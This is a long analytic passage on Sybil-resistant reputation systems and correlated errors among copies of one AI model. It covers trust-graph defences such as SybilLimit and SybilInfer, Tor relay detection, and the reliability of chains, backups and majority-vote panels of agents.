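Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, found a flaw in the proof of a 2011 version of the impossibility result. The proof ignored the work an attacker must do to get its attack edge, the link from an honest identity into its group of Sybils. When that work is counted, a single Sybil no longer brings an unlimited return. The impossibility still holds if adding a new Sybil beside the existing ones doesn't lower their scores, because a hundred Sybils can then collect a hundred times as much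 as one.

When an evaluator computes maximum-flow scores separately for each candidate, an attacker can raise its Sybils' total score by creating more of them, because each can reuse the same flow. The rule still passes the tests that Cheng and Friedman set, since no Sybil can score higher than the attacker that vouches for it. To prevent the total from growing, Stannat and colleagues require, among other conditions, that Sybils vouched for by the same participant together score no more than one of them would alone. This condition also penalises honest newcomers, because an agent that recommends ten good translators has to divide among them the score it could have given to one.

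### A guarantee for every honest group

While the results so far limit what an attacker gains, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) limits what honest users lose, even when most users are malicious. The paper measures this loss against an ideal in which the honest users knew one another from the start and dealt only with one another. Its system suggests whether two users should interact, and they report how much they gained or lost.

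A version of the paper from two years earlier, Christiano (2014), sets out the bound in detail. With N users, T interactions and gains or losses of at most B each, the honest group falls short of the ideal by at most a constant times

B × (N T²)^(1/3)

If each user has k interactions on average and a fraction h of users are honest, the loss per honest user is at most proportional to B k^(2/3) / h. When k rises from 1,000 to 8,000, this limit becomes four times as large, so the limit per interaction halves. The limit does not depend on the size of the community, so two strangers can benefit from a long chain of acquaintances in a very large network.

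The method assigns every pair of users a probability that they should interact, which starts at one. After each interaction, a learning algorithm slightly raises some probabilities and lowers others, according to which changes would have improved past results. The proof depends on the probabilities changing slowly.

The guarantee holds for every honest group at the same time, so the designer does not need to know who is honest, and groups with incompatible tastes can share one system. But N includes the fakes, and each additional one can add about B k^(2/3) to the honest group's total loss. The guarantee therefore limits the damage per identity but not per attacker, which remains a problem when identities are easy to create. Christiano also proves that some loss is unavoidable, because honest users must lose at least on the order of B k^(1/2) per dishonest user to gather enough evidence to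 identify them.

### Copies that earn their trust

These proofs limit the trust that leaks from honest participants to fake ones, so they don't restrict the forty translators in the importer's directory that run the same model. Those translators have separate owners and real customers, and most of their work is good. Under personalised PageRank, each can earn a high f directly from satisfied clients, without using a loop to inflate it. Advogato would accept all forty if real members had certified their owners, and those members would not have been fooled.

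Copies cause another problem when they are also the raters. Suppose 100 translation agents rate samples of one another's work, and 80 of them share a model that misreads a clause found in one in ten contracts. The other 20 run different models and, for simplicity, make no mistakes. Every agent rates honestly by comparing the work with its own reading of the contract.

The copies approve all of one another's summaries, but they reject correct summaries of contracts that contain the clause. For those contracts, the other 20 agents reject the copies' summaries and approve the correct ones. A copy therefore gets good ratings 98 per cent of the time, although it is right only 90 per cent of the time. An agent that is always right gets good ratings only 92 per cent of the time. More ratings of the same kind would make these averages more precise without correcting them. The example leaves out any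 tendency of models to favour work by similar models, which would widen the gap.

EigenTrust doesn't correct the error either. Suppose each agent rates every other agent ten times, once for a contract with the clause. Two copies give each other a local rating of 10, as do two agents that are always right, while one of each give each other 8. Without restarts, an agent's final score is proportional to the sum of the local ratings it receives, and each copy ends up with about 14 per cent more trust than each agent that is always right.

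The method assumes that participants who provide good files will also rate others honestly. That is reasonable for file sharing, where users can usually recognize a decoy file once they open it. Copies of one model are just as honest, but they miss the mistakes they share, so giving more weight to reputable raters also gives more weight to those mistakes.

The choice of starting agents can help. If α is 0.15 and every restart goes to one of the 20 other agents, each of them scores about 1.8 times as much as a copy. But nearly half of their score comes directly from the restarts, and without that part the copies would still be slightly ahead. The client would also have to know in advance which agents run different models, because choosing starting agents by average rating would select copies.

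Shared errors make ratings less informative even when they don't consistently favour one side. Suppose each of the 100 ratings equals an agent's true quality plus an error that averages zero, and all errors have the same typical size. Let ρ be the error correlation between any two copies, and let everyone else's errors be independent. The effective number is the number of independent raters whose average would be as accurate. For a plain average of all 100 ratings, it is

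10,000 / (100 + 6,320ρ)

The table compares this with the best possible weighting, which gives less weight to each copy.

| Error correlation between copies | Effective number, plain average | Effective number, best weighting |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 13.7 | 29.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 22.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 21.0 |

When the 80 copies always err together, the 100 ratings contain only 21 separate opinions, and a plain average gives the copies' shared opinion four fifths of the weight. Even if the correlation between the copies' errors is only 0.1, a client using a plain average would get a more accurate score by discarding the copies' ratings and averaging the other 20. The best weighting avoids this loss, but it requires knowing which raters are copies and how strongly their errors are correlated, and a trust graph contains neither fact.

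Keeping separate scores for different kinds of work may not expose the shared weakness. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, tested such scores on 14 AI agents that performed tasks in simulated phone, payment and music apps. Different agents were best at different kinds of task, and choosing by task gave a small improvement over always using the agent with the best overall record. A program checked whether each task had succeeded, so the agents' opinions of one another didn't matter. Xia and Wang point out that trust in raters matters again when the evidence is ratings that nobody can verify.

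In the translation example, separate scores based on such ratings would make matters worse. For contracts with the troublesome clause, the copies would get about 80 per cent good ratings despite being wrong every time, while the agents that read the clause correctly would get about 19 per cent.

Christiano's guarantee offers more protection, because it applies to every group of users. Importers whose contracts often contain the clause could form one such group with the translators that read it correctly. Over time, they would do nearly as well as if they had used only these translators, even if most other clients were happy with the copies. This works only if the importers notice and report their losses. A misread termination clause may cause no loss until somebody tries to end the contract, perhaps years later, and until then the importer will report a good result.

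The guarantee also adds up the gains from each interaction separately, whereas the value of a second opinion depends on who gave the first. Any ranking used to choose several agents at once has the same limitation. If the importer picks three of the 100 agents at random, all three will be copies about 51 per cent of the time. If there are enough ratings to even out chance differences, the copies will fill the first 80 places in the ranking, so the three agents with the highest scores will always be copies.

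A group metric could avoid this if its designer changed what the capacities limit. In Advogato's network, for example, all the flow to agents that share a model could pass through one extra node with a capacity of one, so that the calculation would accept only one of them. The directory would first have to find out which agents share a model, and it can't learn that from certificates or ratings. Defences that use random walks to look for fake identities in the shape of the graph can't reveal it either, because honest copies may have ordinary connections to many different clients.

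## Finding fake identities from the shape of the trust network

An attacker can freely link its Sybils to one another, but for each attack edge it must win over an honest participant. A large group of Sybils with few attack edges therefore forms a nearly separate cluster in the trust graph. Several methods search for such clusters without rating anyone's work.

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) introduced this approach for networks with no central authority. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) cut the number of Sybils that get through by a factor of nearly 200.

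### What the methods assume

Both methods work only if attack edges are scarce. An edge in their graph represents real-world trust between two people, who create it by exchanging a secret key outside the system. An attacker who persuades one person to do this gets one attack edge, no matter how many Sybils the attacker controls.

The honest part of the network must also be well connected. Yu measures how sparse a cut is by dividing the number of links that cross it by the number of identities it separates from the rest. With 100 attack edges, a group of 1,000 Sybils has a ratio of 0.1, and a group of 100,000 has a ratio of 0.001. If no group of honest members has a ratio as low as 0.001, that ratio identifies the larger group as Sybils.

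A sparse cut doesn't show which side is fake, because the attacker could copy the structure of the honest network, the same attack that defeats symmetric reputation rules. Each member therefore assumes that its own side is the honest one, which may give a dishonest member the wrong answer, but that doesn't matter.

### Walks that stay on one side

Finding the sparsest cut in a large graph takes too much computation, so the methods use random walks instead. These are like EigenTrust's, but they never restart, and each step is equally likely to follow any link from the current node. After enough steps, the last link a walker used is almost equally likely to be any link in the network, wherever the walker started. The number of steps this takes is the network's mixing time. A sparse cut makes the mixing time longer, because a walker rarely takes one of the few links across the cut.

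SybilLimit's walks are about as long as the mixing time of the honest region, so they can reach any part of it but are usually too short to cross an attack edge. A walk that crosses one is called an escaping walk. If there are g attack edges and n honest members, a walk of w steps from a randomly chosen honest member escapes with probability at most gw/n, no matter where the attacker places its edges. This is an average, and walks from members close to an attack edge are more likely to escape. The guarantees therefore leave out a small fraction of honest members.

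### How SybilLimit decides

SybilGuard gives each member one long walk, and a member accepts a newcomer if their two walks cross. In a simulated network of a million honest members, these walks had to be 1,906 steps long. SybilLimit instead gives each member thousands of short walks and compares only their last links, called tails.

1. Every member draws up a random table that assigns a different outgoing link to each incoming link. All walks in a round follow these tables, so two walks that enter a member by the same link stay together from then on.
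2. The newcomer sends its public key along a walk. The member at the end records the key under the walk's tail, which has room for only one key.
3. The network repeats this with fresh tables until the newcomer has registered its key at thousands of tails. The member who wants to check the newcomer, the verifier, collects tails from its own walks in separate rounds.
4. The verifier looks for a tail they have in common and confirms that the newcomer's key is on record there.
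5. The verifier counts each acceptance against one of the shared tails. It rejects the newcomer if this would push that tail's count far above the average.

Two honest members nearly always share a tail, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. The simulated network had 10.9 million links, which gave 21.9 million possible tails because a walk can use a link in either direction. If each member has 10,000 tails, two members share on average 10,000²/21.9 million, or about 4.6. The chance that they share none is about 1 per cent.

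Sybils have fewer opportunities because, in each round, all walks that enter the honest region over the same attack edge merge, so they can end in at most w different places there. Some of the verifier's walks will enter the Sybil region, where the attacker can fake as many matches as it likes, but the limit on each tail restricts how many Sybils are accepted that way.

Yu and colleagues prove that SybilLimit accepts at most on the order of log n Sybils per attack edge, compared with √n log n for SybilGuard. In the million-member network, the difference is large:

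| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steps in each walk | 1,906 | 10 |
| Sybils accepted per attack edge | about 1,900 | about 10 |
| Sybils accepted with 100 attack edges | about 190,000 | about 1,000 |
| Attack edges needed for Sybils to equal honest members | about 500 | about 100,000 |

With 100 attack edges, a ten-step walk escapes into the fake region at most 0.1 per cent of the time, so on average no more than about ten of a verifier's 10,000 walks escape. SybilGuard's single walk could escape up to 19 per cent of the time, which would leave the verifier with no protection.

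No method that relies only on mixing time can keep out every Sybil. An attacker with 100 attack edges could attach a group of five Sybils to each. The enlarged network would still mix about as quickly as an honest network of the same size, so such a method could not distinguish these 500 Sybils from honest newcomers. Yu and colleagues prove that some constant number of Sybils per attack edge can always get through, which puts SybilLimit within a factor of log n of the best possible result. On data from two social networks and a database of scientific co-authors, SybilLimit accepted between 10 and 20 Sybils per attack edge.

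### Estimating which region is honest

Danezis and Mittal, in *SybilInfer*, assume that the verifier can see the whole network, and they calculate how likely each possible set of identities is to be the honest one. Their method runs many short random walks from every identity and records only where each walk started and ended. If T is this record and X is a possible honest set that includes the verifier, Bayes' theorem gives

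P(X honest | T) = P(T | X honest) × P(X honest) / Z

Here P(X honest) is the probability assigned to the set before any walks, and it can be the same for every set. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of all sets add up to one.

Suppose X contains 600 of 1,000 identities. SybilInfer adjusts its walks so that in a well-connected network they end at every identity equally often, so about 60 per cent of the walks from X should end in X. If 95 per cent do, a sparse cut probably separates X from the rest of the network. The method then assigns a walk from X a probability of 0.95/600, or about 0.0016, of ending at any particular identity in X, and 0.05/400, or about 0.0001, of ending at any particular identity outside it. It calculates P(T | X honest) by multiplying the probabilities of all the recorded walks, including those that start outside X.

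Even a small network has too many possible sets of honest identities to check, so SybilInfer samples them. It repeatedly adds or removes one identity, always keeping a change that makes the set more probable and sometimes keeping one that makes it less probable. It estimates the probability that an identity is honest as the share of sampled sets that contain it. An application can then set its own threshold for trusting an identity, depending on how much harm a Sybil could do.

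In a simulated network of 1,000 members, an attacker that controlled 100 of them could add about 100 Sybils without being noticed. If it added more, SybilInfer exposed the whole group, including the original 100. In simulations where the attacker controlled 1 per cent of the members, it ended up with less than 5 per cent of the accepted identities under SybilInfer and over 30 per cent under SybilLimit. But Yu points out that SybilInfer has no proven limit on its errors, and a real attacker can try strategies that the simulations didn't include.

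Danezis and Mittal also ran the method on data from LiveJournal, a blogging site, without adding any Sybils. It found a sparse cut separating about 2,000 of the 33,000 members from the rest. They could not tell whether these accounts were part of a real attack or an honest community with few outside links.

### Honest communities behind sparse cuts

*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SybilInfer and a fourth method, SumUp, and found that all four had trouble when honest users formed separate communities. Each method ranked members of the verifier's own community above everyone else, including honest users in other communities. The rankings agreed on little beyond that. An ordinary algorithm for finding communities, not designed to catch Sybils, worked about as well.

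Viswanath and colleagues then added Sybils to eight real networks and measured how often each method ranked a random honest member above a random Sybil. Guessing would be right half the time. The methods came closer to guessing in networks that divided more clearly into communities, and the correlation between community structure and accuracy was −0.81. In a Facebook network of graduate students, the methods did worse than guessing when the attacker placed the same number of links close to the verifier.

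Yu replies that an attacker with a fixed number of links can target a few verifiers but not all of them, and that the proofs never guaranteed protection for every honest member. This is a fair defence of the proofs, but it also means that a network shouldn't rely on a few trusted members to judge the rest, because the attacker would concentrate its links around them. An agent directory that ran SybilLimit from one position for all its clients would have this weakness.

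Researchers also disagreed about whether real social networks mix quickly, even when they used the same data. Much of the disagreement arose because some first removed members with few links, which shortens the mixing time. SybilLimit's designers removed everyone with fewer than five links, reasoning that a real system could require newcomers to make five. But when Alvisi, Clement and colleagues applied this rule to a network of Wikipedia users in *SoK* (2013), it removed over 85 per cent of them.

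Alvisi and colleagues concluded that a verifier should white-list trustworthy members of its own community rather than try to classify everyone. Their method runs personalised PageRank from the verifier and divides each member's score by its number of links, so that a Sybil can't reach the top just by having many links. They proved that this works for nearly every starting point in a community that mixes quickly and has few links to the outside. On a Facebook network, their method was about as accurate as SybilLimit despite being tested with five times as many attack edges.

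White-listing still fails if each Sybil has many honest links of its own. Alvisi and colleagues cite a study of RenRen, a Chinese social network, where each fake account had many links to honest users and the fakes did not form clusters. When Alvisi and colleagues simulated this attack, SybilLimit, their own method and three others ranked a random honest member above a random Sybil only 34 to 49 per cent of the time. However, sparse cuts do surround some real attacks. On Tuenti, a Spanish network, another team found large clusters of fake accounts with few links to honest users.

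Much simpler checks caught the fake RenRen accounts. Other users had rejected more than half of the friend requests these accounts sent, and the accounts' friends were rarely friends with one another. A rule based on these two facts identified over 98 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged less than 0.5 per cent of honest users.

An attacker can evade the rule by having its Sybils befriend one another, but they then start to form the kind of cluster that random walks can detect. If honest users accept one request in ten, a Sybil gets nine refusals for each honest friend. To raise its acceptance rate to half, it needs eight Sybil friends for each honest one.

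### Looking for similar relays in Tor

These methods require people to vouch for one another, which operators of anonymity relays often don't do. In *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network*, Winter, Ensafi and colleagues (2016) studied nine years of records from Tor, which then had about 7,000 volunteer relays. They concluded that existing Sybil defences did not suit Tor. Its relay operators had no trust links to analyse, and forcing them to create some would drive away those who valued their privacy. Computational puzzles would add little, because anyone running a hundred relays already has to pay for the bandwidth and processing they use.

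Winter and colleagues looked instead for relays that resembled one another, since an operator usually sets up and restarts all its relays together. Their program, sybilhunter, searched the records for

- sudden jumps in the number of relays joining or leaving;
- relays that were online during the same hours;
- relays that kept changing their cryptographic identity;
- relays with similar settings, judged by how many single-character edits would turn one relay's description into another's.

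The largest group found had 4,615 relays, all in Google's cloud. They appeared in December 2014, and the Tor Project removed them within hours. Other groups belonged to academic researchers or seemed to run on hijacked home computers.

Sybilhunter missed six of the roughly twenty groups the study describes. A separate program caught them by sending test traffic through relays and checking it for tampering. Three of these groups redirected people from Bitcoin sites to imitations. Their relays had joined gradually and had little in common except the attack.

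Searching for relays with similar settings was also an unreliable way to find the rest of a known group. When Winter and colleagues started from one malicious relay and searched for its partners, they never found the whole group, and in 59 per cent of searches they found between 30 and 60 per cent of it.

Relays can also behave alike without sharing an operator. In April 2014, the Tor Project blocked about 1,700 relays because their operators had not replaced the relays' keys after the discovery of Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software. These relays had a software flaw in common, but they show up as a large block in sybilhunter's chart of uptimes, much as a Sybil group would.

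### Why copies leave no sparse cut

Honest agents that run the same model may also behave alike, but their owners link with customers and partners for other reasons. The examples below are calculations on assumed networks, not experiments with real agents.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 agents run one model, and each agent has ten links to partners that its owner chose without regard to model. At each step, a random walk at one of these copies has a 20 per cent chance of moving to an agent with a different model, so about 89 per cent of walks that start at a copy will leave the copies within ten steps. If the 800 agents were Sybils with the same number of links but only ten attack edges, only about 1 per cent of walks would leave them within ten steps. SybilLimit would accept the honest copies as readily as any other honest agent.

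Ratings by copies wouldn't create a sparse cut either. In the earlier example of 100 translation agents, the 80 copies rated one another slightly higher than they rated the 20 agents running different models, because the copies shared a misreading. If a walker chose links in proportion to those ratings, about 17 per cent of its steps from a copy would lead to one of those 20 agents, compared with 20 per cent if the ratings were equal.

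The sparse cuts in a network of agents are more likely to divide agents by owner, platform or language. If agents that translate Vietnamese contracts mostly deal with one another, a verifier elsewhere may mistake them for Sybils. It would then lose access to honest agents, some of which may run different models and so be especially useful for a second opinion.

White-listing can make this worse, because the agents that are easiest to verify as genuine can also be the most likely to fail together. Suppose the importer uses a business platform with 100 agents, 95 of which run the platform's default model. Another 900 agents work elsewhere, and 180 of them run that model. If few links lead out of the platform, the importer's white-list of 100 agents will consist mainly of those on the platform. Three agents drawn at random from the platform will all run the default model about 86 per cent of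 the time, compared with about 2 per cent for three drawn from the whole network.

Copies of one model can also undermine the assumption that attack edges are scarce. SybilLimit treats a hijacked honest member as a Sybil, so all its links to honest members become attack edges. If one trick can hijack every agent that runs a certain model, the attacker gains all their links at once. Members of the simulated million-member network had about 22 links each, so hijacking 5,000 agents, or half a per cent of the network, would give the attacker more than 100,000 attack edges. With that many, SybilLimit would accept as many Sybils as honest members.

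These methods can still limit how many identities a single operator can add to the network, whichever models it runs, but only if the links represent trust between owners. If every satisfied customer counted as a link, an operator could give each of its Sybils many links to honest customers by doing small jobs well, and the result would resemble the attack on RenRen.

If an operator fools three owners and SybilLimit performs as it did in the experiments, it will accept between 30 and 60 of the operator's Sybils, even if the operator creates a million. That limit is useful in a network of 100,000 agents, but in the importer's directory of fifty translators, 30 Sybils would make up more than a third of the accepted identities.

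## What shared errors do to chains, backups and votes

Honest copies pass the tests for fake identities, so a client can easily end up hiring several of them. How much that matters depends on how the client uses them. The importer might arrange three agents in a chain, where the first extracts the text of a contract, the second translates it and the third summarises it. It might use one agent and keep the other two as backups, or it might give all three the same job and follow the majority.

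### A model with one shared outcome

Suppose each agent fails on a fraction q of its jobs. On any given job, with probability ρ, all the agents share a single outcome, which is a failure with probability q. Otherwise each agent succeeds or fails independently, again failing with probability q. The chance that two particular agents both fail is then

ρq + (1 − ρ)q²

If q is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, both agents fail 5.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for independent agents. When one agent fails, the other also fails 55 per cent of the time. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the next section covers measured correlations.

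Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, apply this model to repeated calls to one language model and show that the error correlation between any two calls is exactly ρ. Reliability engineers have long used the similar beta-factor model, which attributes a fraction of each component's failures to a shared cause that disables all the components at once. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the beta-factor model to three AI agents and adds that the rule combining their answers can also fail, a risk that extra agents do not reduce.

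### Three agents in a chain, in reserve or on a panel

The same reasoning gives a formula for each arrangement of three agents:

- A chain, in which all three must succeed, works with probability ρ(1 − q) + (1 − ρ)(1 − q)³.
- Backups, of which only one must succeed, all fail with probability ρq + (1 − ρ)q³.
- A majority is wrong with probability ρq + (1 − ρ)(3q² − 2q³).

With q at 0.1, the results are:

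| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain succeeds | 72.9% | 74.6% | 81.5% | 90% |
| All backups fail | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.05% | 10% |
| Majority is wrong | 2.8% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 10% |

Correlation between errors helps chains but hurts backups and votes. The agents make the same average number of errors in every column, but a higher correlation concentrates those errors on fewer jobs. A chain benefits because one failure ruins a job and a second failure on the same job does no further harm. Backups and votes rely on some agents succeeding where another has failed, which happens less often when errors coincide.

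*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that dependence between two agents changes their chance of both succeeding in a chain and their chance of both failing as backups by the same amount, the covariance of their outcomes. Here that is 4.5 percentage points, so the chain succeeds 85.5 per cent of the time instead of 81, and the backups both fail 5.5 per cent of the time instead of 1. Multiplying reliabilities as if the agents were independent therefore underestimates the reliability of chains of copies and overestimates that of backups.

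The benefit to a chain may be smaller in practice, because its members do different work. One copy of a model may struggle to translate a contract that another copy can easily summarise.

Backups also work only if the client notices that the first agent has failed. A crash is obvious, but the importer has to compare answers to catch a misread clause. Three independent agents with these error rates agree on 73 per cent of jobs and are all wrong on about one in 730 of those. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, they agree on 86.5 per cent of jobs and are all wrong on about one in 17 of those.

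The importer can't tell the two kinds of unanimity apart. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) also shows that good independent panels can look unreliable. If twenty independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, but the user sees at least two dissenters on about 61 per cent of questions.

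Shared errors also make reviewers less effective. To estimate the proportion of errors a reviewer will catch, Anchan and Sen multiply the proportion it would normally catch by the probability that it doesn't share their cause. Suppose a translator is wrong on 10 per cent of jobs, the reviewer normally catches 90 per cent of errors, and a retry fails one time in ten. An independent reviewer cuts the error rate to 1.9 per cent. A reviewer that shares the cause of half the translator's errors catches only 45 per cent of them, and the error rate falls only to about 6 per cent.

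### Why a larger panel stops helping

As a panel grows, majority voting averages out independent errors but not shared ones. In the common-outcome model, the error rate of the vote falls towards ρq, which is 5 per cent in the example, but never below it.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses the same formula but draws the wrong conclusion from it. For eleven agents that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time and a target of 3.4 errors per million, it reports that the system can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. At that correlation, the formula gives an error rate of nearly 5 per cent, hardly better than a single agent's. Even with an unlimited number of agents, the system would meet the target only if the correlation were below about 0.00007.

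A client with a fixed budget may do better to use it all on one agent. Anchan and Sen compare many short attempts with one long one, and find that when the budget is large enough, the approach with the lower error floor does better. In the example, one copy with plenty of time to think would eventually beat any panel of copies with little time, if it could get its error rate below 5 per cent.

### What a single correlation leaves out

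The common-outcome model assumes that all agents have the same error rate and that errors are equally correlated between every pair. It also treats each answer as either right or wrong. When wrong answers can differ, as in a translation, the correct answer may win with fewer than half the votes, so the model can underestimate how often voting gives the right answer.

Even under these assumptions, the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often the majority of a panel of three will be wrong. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) uses a different statistical model, in which each case has its own difficulty, drawn from a beta distribution, and the agents err independently given that difficulty. With the same 10 per cent error rate and correlation of 0.5, the majority is wrong 8.8 per cent of the time rather than 6.4 per cent.

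The full range of error rates for the majority is wider still, even with each agent's error rate and the pairwise correlation the same as in the example. The majority would be wrong 5.5 per cent of the time if all three agents failed together on 5.5 per cent of jobs and every other failure affected one agent alone. It could be wrong 14.5 per cent of the time, more often than a single agent, if nearly all failures affected exactly two agents at once.

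The same uncertainty affects the floor for large panels. In Anchan and Sen's example, agents fail 5.5 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.12. The floor is 0.7 per cent under the common-outcome model, but could be anywhere up to 3.1 per cent under other patterns of dependence with the same two figures. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses another pattern, in which a hidden, normally distributed factor pushes all the agents towards or away from the right answer. In that model too, the error of a large panel stays above zero, and perfectly correlated agents gain nothing from voting.

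Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if a fitted model overstates a system's reliability, collecting more data narrows the margin of error around the wrong value, until the stated lower limit is almost certain to be too high. They propose instead measuring how often particular groups of agents succeed together, then calculating the worst case consistent with those measurements. For a chain of four agents, data on individuals and pairs gave a guaranteed success rate of at least 24.6 per cent. Adding data on groups of three raised it to 41.2 per cent.

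The common-outcome model is therefore better for showing the direction and rough size of an effect than for certifying a particular system.

### The remailer rule with shared failures

In Dingledine and Syverson's example of their pool-size rule, up to 38.3 per cent of the pool is bad, and the chance of drawing twelve bad relays is 0.383¹², or 1 in 100,000.

Suppose a directory borrows the rule to select twelve translators, with "bad" now meaning that an agent will misread the contract at hand. If the correlation between their errors is only 0.1, the chance that all twelve misread it is

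0.1 × 0.383 + 0.9 × 0.383¹² ≈ 0.038

The risk is 3.8 per cent, about 3,800 times the intended 1 in 100,000. Choosing more agents hardly helps, since going from six to twelve lowers the risk only from 4.1 to 3.8 per cent. Widening the pool to the whole directory, where 20 per cent of agents are bad, still leaves a risk of 2 per cent. Getting back to 1 in 100,000 would require a pool in which only about one agent in 10,000 was bad.

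Shared weaknesses can undermine the rule even when it protects anonymity. If a single software flaw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving an attacker control of every relay, that risk alone is 100 times what the users in the example would accept.

### How many independent agents a group of copies is worth

To derive the effective number for a group of copies, give each of m agents a score of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each score has variance q(1 − q), and each pair of scores has covariance ρq(1 − q). The variance of the average score combines m variances with m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m²:

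q(1 − q) × [1 + ρ(m − 1)] / m

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses this formula to explain why adding agents doesn't always make a vote more reliable. For n independent agents, the variance would be q(1 − q)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

n = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

As m grows, n approaches 1/ρ, so if ρ is 0.5, even a million copies would be equivalent to fewer than two independent agents. The forty copies in the importer's directory are equivalent to about 8.2 independent agents if ρ is 0.1, and about 1.95 if it is 0.5.

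Bara traces the formula to survey sampling, where people from the same household or village tend to give similar answers, so a sample of them carries less information than its size suggests. He shows that the formula measures the information in a set of reports exactly when their errors follow a bell curve and every pair of errors is equally correlated, but not in general.

The effective number measures how precise an average is, and it can overstate a voting panel's reliability. In the common-outcome model, 41 copies that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.1, have an effective number of 8.2. Their majority is wrong 1 per cent of the time. A majority of only five independent agents with the same individual error rate would be wrong slightly less often, 0.86 per cent of the time.

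### Juries whose members share causes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100 per cent as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

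Voters who never communicate can still violate the independence condition. *Jury Theorems* (2021), a survey in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, lists causes that votes can share, including the evidence, the concepts and methods people use to interpret it, and the conditions in which they work. When copies of a model read the same contract, they share the evidence and most of the method. Votes from different models can be correlated too. *Unanimously Bullish* collected stock-market calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek and found that the majority was right 59.9 per cent of the time, about as often as a single model. If the calls had been independent, the expected figure would have been 64.9 per cent.

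Later theorems allow some dependence between voters. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) describes Ladha's 1992 result that a large group's majority vote still approaches certainty if the average covariance between voters is small enough. Pivato extends the result to many other voting rules, provided the average covariance shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Copies of one model don't meet this condition, because the average correlation between them stays at ρ however many vote. In a large group split evenly among k unrelated models, the average correlation is about ρ/k, so the group can approach certainty only if it keeps adding models.

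Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain why a jury can be wrong however large it is. In one of their examples, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Adding jurors doesn't help if they all see the same hair. If ten jurors have voted wrongly, the evidence is probably misleading, and the eleventh is likely to vote wrongly too. Dietrich and List prove that as a jury grows, its reliability approaches the probability that an ideal observer would reach the right verdict from the same evidence.

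This theorem is still too optimistic for copies. Its jurors interpret the evidence independently and usually correctly, so voting removes their misreadings and leaves only the faults in the evidence. Copies may all misread sound evidence in the same way. Bara finds the same two limits in his model, one set by errors in the source and a lower one when the readers' errors are also correlated.

The encyclopedia survey also describes a conflict between Condorcet's two conditions. Voters' errors look independent only after one accounts for everything that affects all the voters. But when the circumstances are specified in that much detail, most voters will be wrong in some of them.

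Shared errors limit how much a panel of copies can improve on a single copy. Suppose a clause that confuses the model appears in a tenth of contracts. A copy gets 80 per cent of those contracts wrong and only 2 per cent of the others, so its overall error rate is 9.8 per cent. A panel of three copies is wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. As the panel grows, it becomes almost always right about ordinary contracts and almost always wrong about those with the clause, so its error rate approaches 10 per cent, slightly worse than a single copy's.

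The copies in this example have an error correlation of about 0.62. The common-outcome model predicts a floor of 6.1 per cent from that correlation and the error rate. The true floor is the proportion of contracts on which a copy is more likely to be wrong than right, and a client can't calculate that proportion from an average correlation.

### Estimating one copy's reliability from another's record

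Shared weights also have an advantage, because one copy's record is evidence about the others. An ordinary reputation system has no record of a newcomer, but a client that can verify which model the newcomer runs can start with an estimate of its reliability.

The estimate needs two levels, because copies differ in their prompts and tools:

agent's success rate = model's average success rate + deviation due to prompt and tools

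Suppose the models in a directory have an average success rate of 80 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between models. Differences in prompts and tools add a standard deviation of 5 points between copies of the same model. Agent A has succeeded on 90 of 100 jobs. Agent B runs the same model but has no record.

A's score is 10 points above the average for some combination of three reasons. Its model may be good, its prompt and tools may be good, or it may have been lucky. The variances of these three components, in squared percentage points, are

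- 10² = 100 for the model;
- 5² = 25 for the prompt and tools;
- 90 × 10 / 100 = 9 for luck over 100 jobs.

Only the first component carries over to B. It accounts for 100/134 of the total, or about 75 per cent, so the client should credit B with about 7.5 of A's 10 extra points. A's record therefore raises the client's estimate for B from 80 to 87.5 per cent and reduces the standard deviation from about 11 points to about 7. For A itself, the estimate is about 89 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

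The borrowed record is less useful if prompts and tools matter more. Anchan and Sen cite two studies in which the choice of scaffold affected agents' test scores as much as the choice of model did. If both standard deviations in the example are 10 points, the estimate for B falls to about 85 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with 14 without the borrowed record.

B's own results should gradually replace the borrowed estimate. In the original example, the two should get about equal weight after twenty jobs. If B succeeds on sixteen of those twenty, the estimate falls from 87.5 to about 84 per cent.

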